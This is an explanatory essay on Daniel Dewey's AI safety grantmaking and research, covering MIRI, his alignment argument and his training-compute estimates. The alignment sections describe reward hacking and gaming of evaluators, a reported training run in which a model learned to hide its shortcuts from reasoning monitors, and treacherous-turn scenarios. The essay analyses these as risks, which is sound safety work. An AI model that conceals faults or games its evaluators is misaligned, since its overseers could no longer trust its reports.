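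Dewey also wanted to support students directly. In 2018 Open Philanthropy chose the first seven Open Phil AI Fellows from more than 180 applicants, at a cost of about $1,245,000 over five years. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists eight more, for about $2,325,000. Open Philanthropy added ten fellows in 2020, for about $2.3 million, and five in 2021, for about $1 million. Dewey was the investigator for all four classes, jointly with Catherine Olsson in 2020.

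The fellows did not have to be working on safety already. Noam Brown, from the first class, had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Other fellows' research was closer to Dewey's concerns. Dan Hendrycks was designing tests of how well a model's behaviour matches human values, and Ethan Perez was looking for ways to train systems to answer questions that people cannot.

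All four classes together cost less than a quarter of one grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a recommended grant of $30 million over three years, and said that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by this partnership than by the research it would fund. It argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a lab at the frontier would probably have far more influence than a group that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

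The writer Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI something more valuable than the $30 million, which was the approval of a funder that people trusted on AI safety. OpenAI had pledges of about a billion dollars, so he reasoned that the money could not be what it mainly wanted. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He added in the comments that if the money did significantly affect OpenAI's size, the grant was helping to expand an organization that he believed increased the risk. One reader replied that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that there was no evidence it needed anyone's approval.

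Hoffman was right that a grant of this kind is also an endorsement. Whether it was a bad bargain depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, and outsiders have little evidence of that. Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough review after three years but apparently never published one. Karnofsky gave a partial assessment in his interview with Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, all else being equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI had done more harm than good, and thought it took the risks more seriously than another company in its place probably would have. He also said the grant had to be judged separately from OpenAI as a whole, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

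### The review of MIRI's research

MIRI, where Dewey had once been a research associate, was harder to judge. Much of its work belonged to highly reliable agent design (HRAD), a programme to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled mathematical way. One topic was logical uncertainty. The billionth digit of pi is fixed, but a computer without time to calculate it should presumably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. HRAD researchers wanted a general theory of such judgements. They also studied how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should decide when others can predict its choices, and how it can trust a successor more powerful than itself.

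In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisors, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the four written papers, while Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, which MIRI had presented in person. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Overall, the advisors thought the five results matched what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, though one paper impressed its outside reviewer. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the work was good, so the unfavorable overall assessment is weaker evidence against the work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years.

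Dewey published a fuller judgement in 2017. MIRI's case, as Dewey and Karnofsky understood it, had three premises:

1. Advanced AI will have an enormous impact, and people will be unable to intervene once many such systems become capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

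Researchers therefore need such a description before anyone builds the system. Dewey accepted the first premise and agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that existing theories, such as AIXI, were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced system they could not describe well enough to trust. He disagreed about whether HRAD would provide the description.

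Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical theory of this kind had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. AIXI was the closest example, and at most it had inspired a few researchers. A theory might also need too much computation to be useful, or rely on concepts that do not fit the way neural networks work. Dewey also had doubts because few AI researchers supported HRAD. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities could explain the lack of support, since philosophers had also paid little attention to its decision theory, which he thought was very good. But researchers at Berkeley had taken up other MIRI topics, such as how to build a system that lets people correct it, so poor communication was unlikely to be the whole explanation.

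Dewey's third reservation was that he saw a better option, learning to reason from humans, which was largely based on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. To reach a terrible decision, it would have to follow a series of steps that people endorse. It could also ask for help when a situation was unfamiliar. It would not need a perfect model of human values, because even a rough one would include the fact that people do not want to be killed or manipulated. Dewey conceded that researchers had done little work on this approach, that it might fail for systems much more capable than people, and that it might need parts of HRAD.

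Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. After also accounting for researchers' lack of interest, Dewey gave mature HRAD work about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research. Dewey was also about 75% confident that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising. With that included, the chance that HRAD would be very helpful fell to about 10%, the figure that mattered for funding.

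Dewey gave no formula for the last step. Suppose the 75% is the chance that the alternative works, and HRAD matters only if it fails. If the two were independent, the answer would be 20% × 25% = 5%. To get 10%, HRAD must have a better chance in exactly the cases where the alternative fails:

P(alternative fails) × P(HRAD helps, given that it fails) = 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10

Much of Dewey's remaining confidence in HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from current machine learning, in which case methods that suit current systems might fail. He also gave weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whose judgement on AI risk he respected. He thought it would be a mistake to put their chance of being closer to the truth as low as 1%.

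Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough to justify some funding, especially because few other funders would support HRAD. But HRAD did less than other safety work to bring machine learning researchers into the field. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to test its ideas, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Today's leading AI systems learn from human writing and human ratings and draw little on HRAD, which supports one of Dewey's points. It does not show that learning from people is safe, because approval is a poor guide when people misunderstand what they are approving.

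### Soares's reply and MIRI's later funding

Nate Soares called Dewey's account a decent summary but wanted to change the third premise. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the system did not work, or that its developers could see it was misaligned. He worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

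Soares also defended basic theory. He argued that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and that better precedents were Shannon's work on information, Turing's on computation and Bayes's on probability. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to deal with it. Dewey asked which failures HRAD would prevent. He was confused because Soares stressed foreseeable failures but also said that MIRI did not choose its problems to match particular failures. A further reply on MIRI's behalf said that a better general understanding should help with many known failures at once, including deception and unstable goals.

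The examples show that abstract theory can be extremely useful, but none of them is a complete description of an ideal agent. They therefore support theoretical research in general more than HRAD, and Dewey's request for a case where this approach had worked remained largely unanswered.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support a few months later. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years, with Beckstead as investigator. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Most of its advisors' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but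 it now saw a stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, an amount a committee set by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750 in 2020, which brought the total of the four general grants to about $14.6 million.

MIRI had started a second research agenda, on machine learning, in 2016. In January 2024 it announced a much larger change, putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, a far more pessimistic view than Dewey's in 2017.

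## Independent alignment work after grantmaking

By May 2021, Dewey had left his role as Open Philanthropy's program officer for potential risks from advanced AI. That month, Open Philanthropy recommended a $175,000 grant to him and described him as "formerly" in the role. The exact date of his departure and the reason for it are not on record. He had probably left recently, since he was an investigator for the 2021 class of AI fellows.

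The first grant paid for an alignment project and related field building. Dewey planned to summarize existing research and look into projects that might be valuable, partly to help junior researchers see how they could contribute. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended another $175,000 for him to continue a website on how AI poses a global risk and work on proposals for safety experiments. Open Philanthropy was Dewey's former employer, and his former colleague Nick Beckstead investigated the first grant. The grants are therefore not an outsider's endorsement of Dewey's arguments, though this doesn't count against the arguments themselves. No paper or post by Dewey dated after 2022 is on record.

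The website had three pages: a case for taking the risk seriously, an estimate of how large future training runs could be, and notes on how very capable models might be trained and become influential. *My understanding of the alignment problem* introduced the site to other researchers. In it, Dewey wrote that none of the ideas was particularly new and that they were not consensus views. He wanted a short argument about how models could behave in different situations that avoided disputes over what counts as "agency" or "optimization". The argument rests on two problems with current training methods, which he named evaluation breakdown and high-level distribution shift.

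### Evaluation breakdown

In reinforcement learning, people or an automated reward function score a model's behaviour. Evaluation breakdown begins when that behaviour becomes too sophisticated for either to understand fully. In many domains the model can then earn good scores by hiding bad outcomes, exaggerating good ones and controlling what the evaluator sees. Dewey compared this to a company that uses its money, staff and expertise to hide the harm it causes from regulators and the public. The model would appear to work as intended, so nobody would have an obvious reason to stop using it.

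Greater ability makes this worse. Suppose a model manages a fund that has had a mediocre year. An honest report scores 6 out of 10, while a report that conceals the losses scores 9 if the evaluator misses them and 0 if the evaluator finds them. If p is the chance of discovery, concealment scores 9 × (1 − p) on average, which beats honesty whenever p is below one third. The scoring therefore teaches a clumsy model that is usually caught to be honest, but teaches a model skilful enough to be caught less than a third of the time to conceal losses. This fits Dewey's 2014 reward engineering principle.

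Google reported a case of this kind in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working toward an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

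If the 26% rise fairly measures the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the evaluator's access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

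The result supports the part of Dewey's argument about incentives. The model learned to hide a fault because training punished the visible sign of it, and it needed no elaborate plan to deceive anyone. The result gives little support to the other part of his argument, that evaluators will eventually be unable to understand what a model does. Google's researchers could still find the shortcuts by examining the solutions, which they could not do in a full breakdown, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of them.

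### High-level distribution shift and Ngo's objection

Dewey's other problem, which better evaluation would not solve, was that a model may behave badly outside its training distribution, the range of situations covered in its training. Often the model becomes incompetent, as when an image classifier fails on blurred photographs. Dewey was more worried about changes to the model's broader situation that leave the basic workings of the world the same. The model can then still predict events and plan well, but it may use those abilities for something its developers never intended.

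Some of Dewey's examples involve new opportunities. A model might commit fraud once it can get away with it, manipulate a country's politics once it has the resources, or create an addictive product once the technology exists. In others, the model keeps pursuing a goal that used to be a reasonable stand-in for good performance. It might continue to maximize a company's profit during a national emergency, or sales after it becomes clear that the product is harmful.

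The two problems roughly match what other researchers call outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective rewards what people want. Evaluation breakdown is mostly a failure of outer alignment, since the scores reward concealment. Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that objective, rather than something else that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. A high-level shift can expose the difference. Dewey used his own names because people define the usual terms differently. He credited the underlying ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.

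Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that distribution shift does not capture the real danger. A model could stay in the same environment and become more intelligent during training until it realizes that it could make a "treacherous turn", which means behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once it can succeed. Ngo also pointed out that humans developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other animals in their ancestral environment, then used them to change that environment, so the shift was a result of the underlying problem. Ngo added that everything in the real world constantly undergoes distribution shift, so the concept doesn't narrow anything down.

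Dewey replied that both cases fit his framework. If a model becomes capable of new harmful behaviour during training, either its evaluators fail to recognize the behaviour as harmful, or training never includes the situations that would bring it out. Good behaviour from an earlier version of a model doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a later one. Humans trained only in the ancestral environment would have been seen to do little harm to other species, but they then created new situations in which they did a great deal of harm. Dewey considered this a clear shift. He allowed that unusual training methods might produce failures outside his two categories, but thought the two were the most obvious ways for current deep learning to go systematically wrong.

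Ngo answered that any catastrophe is a distribution shift under this definition, since the model did not cause catastrophes in training. He made a comparison that he admitted was unfair: explaining the danger from humans by saying that some of them now live in different places. He said that this would be true, but that "the danger is being driven by our cognition".

Ngo's claim about the definition goes slightly too far, because a model can also do harm unnoticed during training, which Dewey counts as evaluation breakdown. But Ngo is right on the main point. Dewey's categories sort failures by how developers missed them, which helps with planning tests but does not explain why one change of situation is harmless and another disastrous. The categories leave out the change that matters in Dewey's own fraud example, which is that the model can now get away with fraud. Only a model that understands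 its position would notice that change. Developers can prepare a model for an unfamiliar emergency by training it on more emergencies. Training it on staged opportunities for fraud works less well if it can tell them from real ones, because it can behave well in every test and wait for a real opportunity.

Dewey hoped to find out which research projects would lead to training methods that avoid both problems, and he thought clear progress from year to year looked achievable.

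### An estimate of future training runs

Both problems become more serious as models become more capable, so Dewey also asked how capable they could get. In *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), he estimated, to within a few powers of ten, whether developers could afford to train models that match human abilities. He relied heavily on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which was about 160 pages long, compared with about 10 for his.

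The calculation starts with how much a large future training run might cost. The largest runs known in 2020 had each cost a few million dollars, but physics and space projects can cost far more. Dewey based his lower budget on the Large Hadron Collider, which costs about $1 billion a year to run. For the upper budget, he used the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which each took about 1% of American GDP a year for a few years. Scaled to the 2020 economy, that would be roughly $60 billion and $140 billion a year, so a national AI project might spend up to $100 billion on a single run.

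Next comes the price of computation. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Computing had become about ten times cheaper every five to ten years between 1970 and 2010, and Dewey expected a dollar to buy between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ operations after a few more decades. Multiplying budgets by prices gives

10⁹ dollars × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar = 10²⁸ operations

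10¹¹ dollars × 10²³ operations per dollar = 10³⁴ operations

To find out what such runs could produce, Dewey used a scaling law that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues had published in 2020. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it does its task:

L = [ (N₀ / N)^(a/b) + D₀ / D ]^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of pieces of training data. Researchers find N₀, D₀, a and b by experiment. The loss falls as either N or D grows, but with diminishing returns. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Dewey found that L is smallest when D grows in proportion to N^(a/b). He took a/b to lie between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs only 10 times as much data, and at 1 it needs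 100 times as much. As a check, he put the amount of computation used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into the formula. This gave 127 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's actual 175 billion, though the test is weak because the same research had guided GPT-3's design.

The last step is a comparison with the brain. Joe Carlsmith had estimated from neuroscience that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. A model does about 10 operations per parameter each time it runs, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters to do a second's worth of brain computation in a single run. Dewey then doubled this to 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters, because a model that makes the best use of a limited training budget has to be slightly more than twice as large as a fully trained one to reach the same loss.

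Dewey meant this as an upper bound on the size needed for any task a person can do within a second. He assumed that evolution tuned the whole brain perfectly for each such task, which he considered highly unlikely. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify separate settings for 10¹⁴ synapses. He also bet that a model with these one-second abilities could chain them together into longer reasoning and planning.

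The data estimate is the weakest part. Dewey calculated that models at the upper bound would need between 10¹² and 10²⁶ pieces of data, depending mostly on how often the task gives useful feedback. Multiplying the extremes of size and data gives a range of about 10²⁴ to 10⁴² operations to train such a model. The lower figure is well within reach, but the upper one is 100 million times larger than the biggest run Dewey considered. He concluded there was a reasonable chance that foreseeable runs would be large enough to match or exceed human abilities on all but the tasks that are hardest to train. This was clearest for huge national projects 20 to 50 years away, but many abilities could come much sooner. His conclusion is compatible with his 2017 forecast for transformative AI, though it doesn't include a date.

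The estimate also complicates the approach Dewey had preferred in 2017, learning to reason from humans. People could directly label or supervise only a tiny fraction of so much data. Most of the evaluation would have to be automatic, and an automatic evaluator can break down too.

In mid-2022 Dewey added a note saying the page already felt out of date. Models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla seemed to perform better when developers used extra computation for more data instead of a larger model. Dewey had not checked how this affected his figures, but he still considered the basic argument and broad conclusions reasonable. This approach would make the best model for a given budget smaller, so parameter counts are a poorer guide to ability than his estimate implies.

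Training runs have so far stayed below Dewey's range. The largest known run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Dewey's lower figure is 20 times that. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, also below Dewey's $1 billion. If a run of Grok 4's size cost $500 million, a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ operations, ten times as many as in 2020. That matches the faster of the two historical trends Dewey considered.

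Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁸ operations would come less than two years after Grok 4. But growth may be slower. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Longer training times have also supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Even so, the lower end of Dewey's range now looks years away rather than decades.

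AI capabilities have grown faster than these totals suggest. In December 2026 McCandlish, by then at Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, and is under a hundredth of Dewey's lower figure. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. On this evidence, Dewey was far too cautious in assuming no significant improvement in algorithms for 20 to 50 years, though he had warned that such improvements could greatly reduce the computation needed.

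Some researchers now prefer to track loss, the L in Dewey's formula, instead of computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend for OpenAI's models, and Kaplan (2026) later did the same for Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger budgets, but Kaplan's figures cover only the first stage of training and leave out reinforcement learning, during which the Gemini model learned not to disclose its shortcuts.
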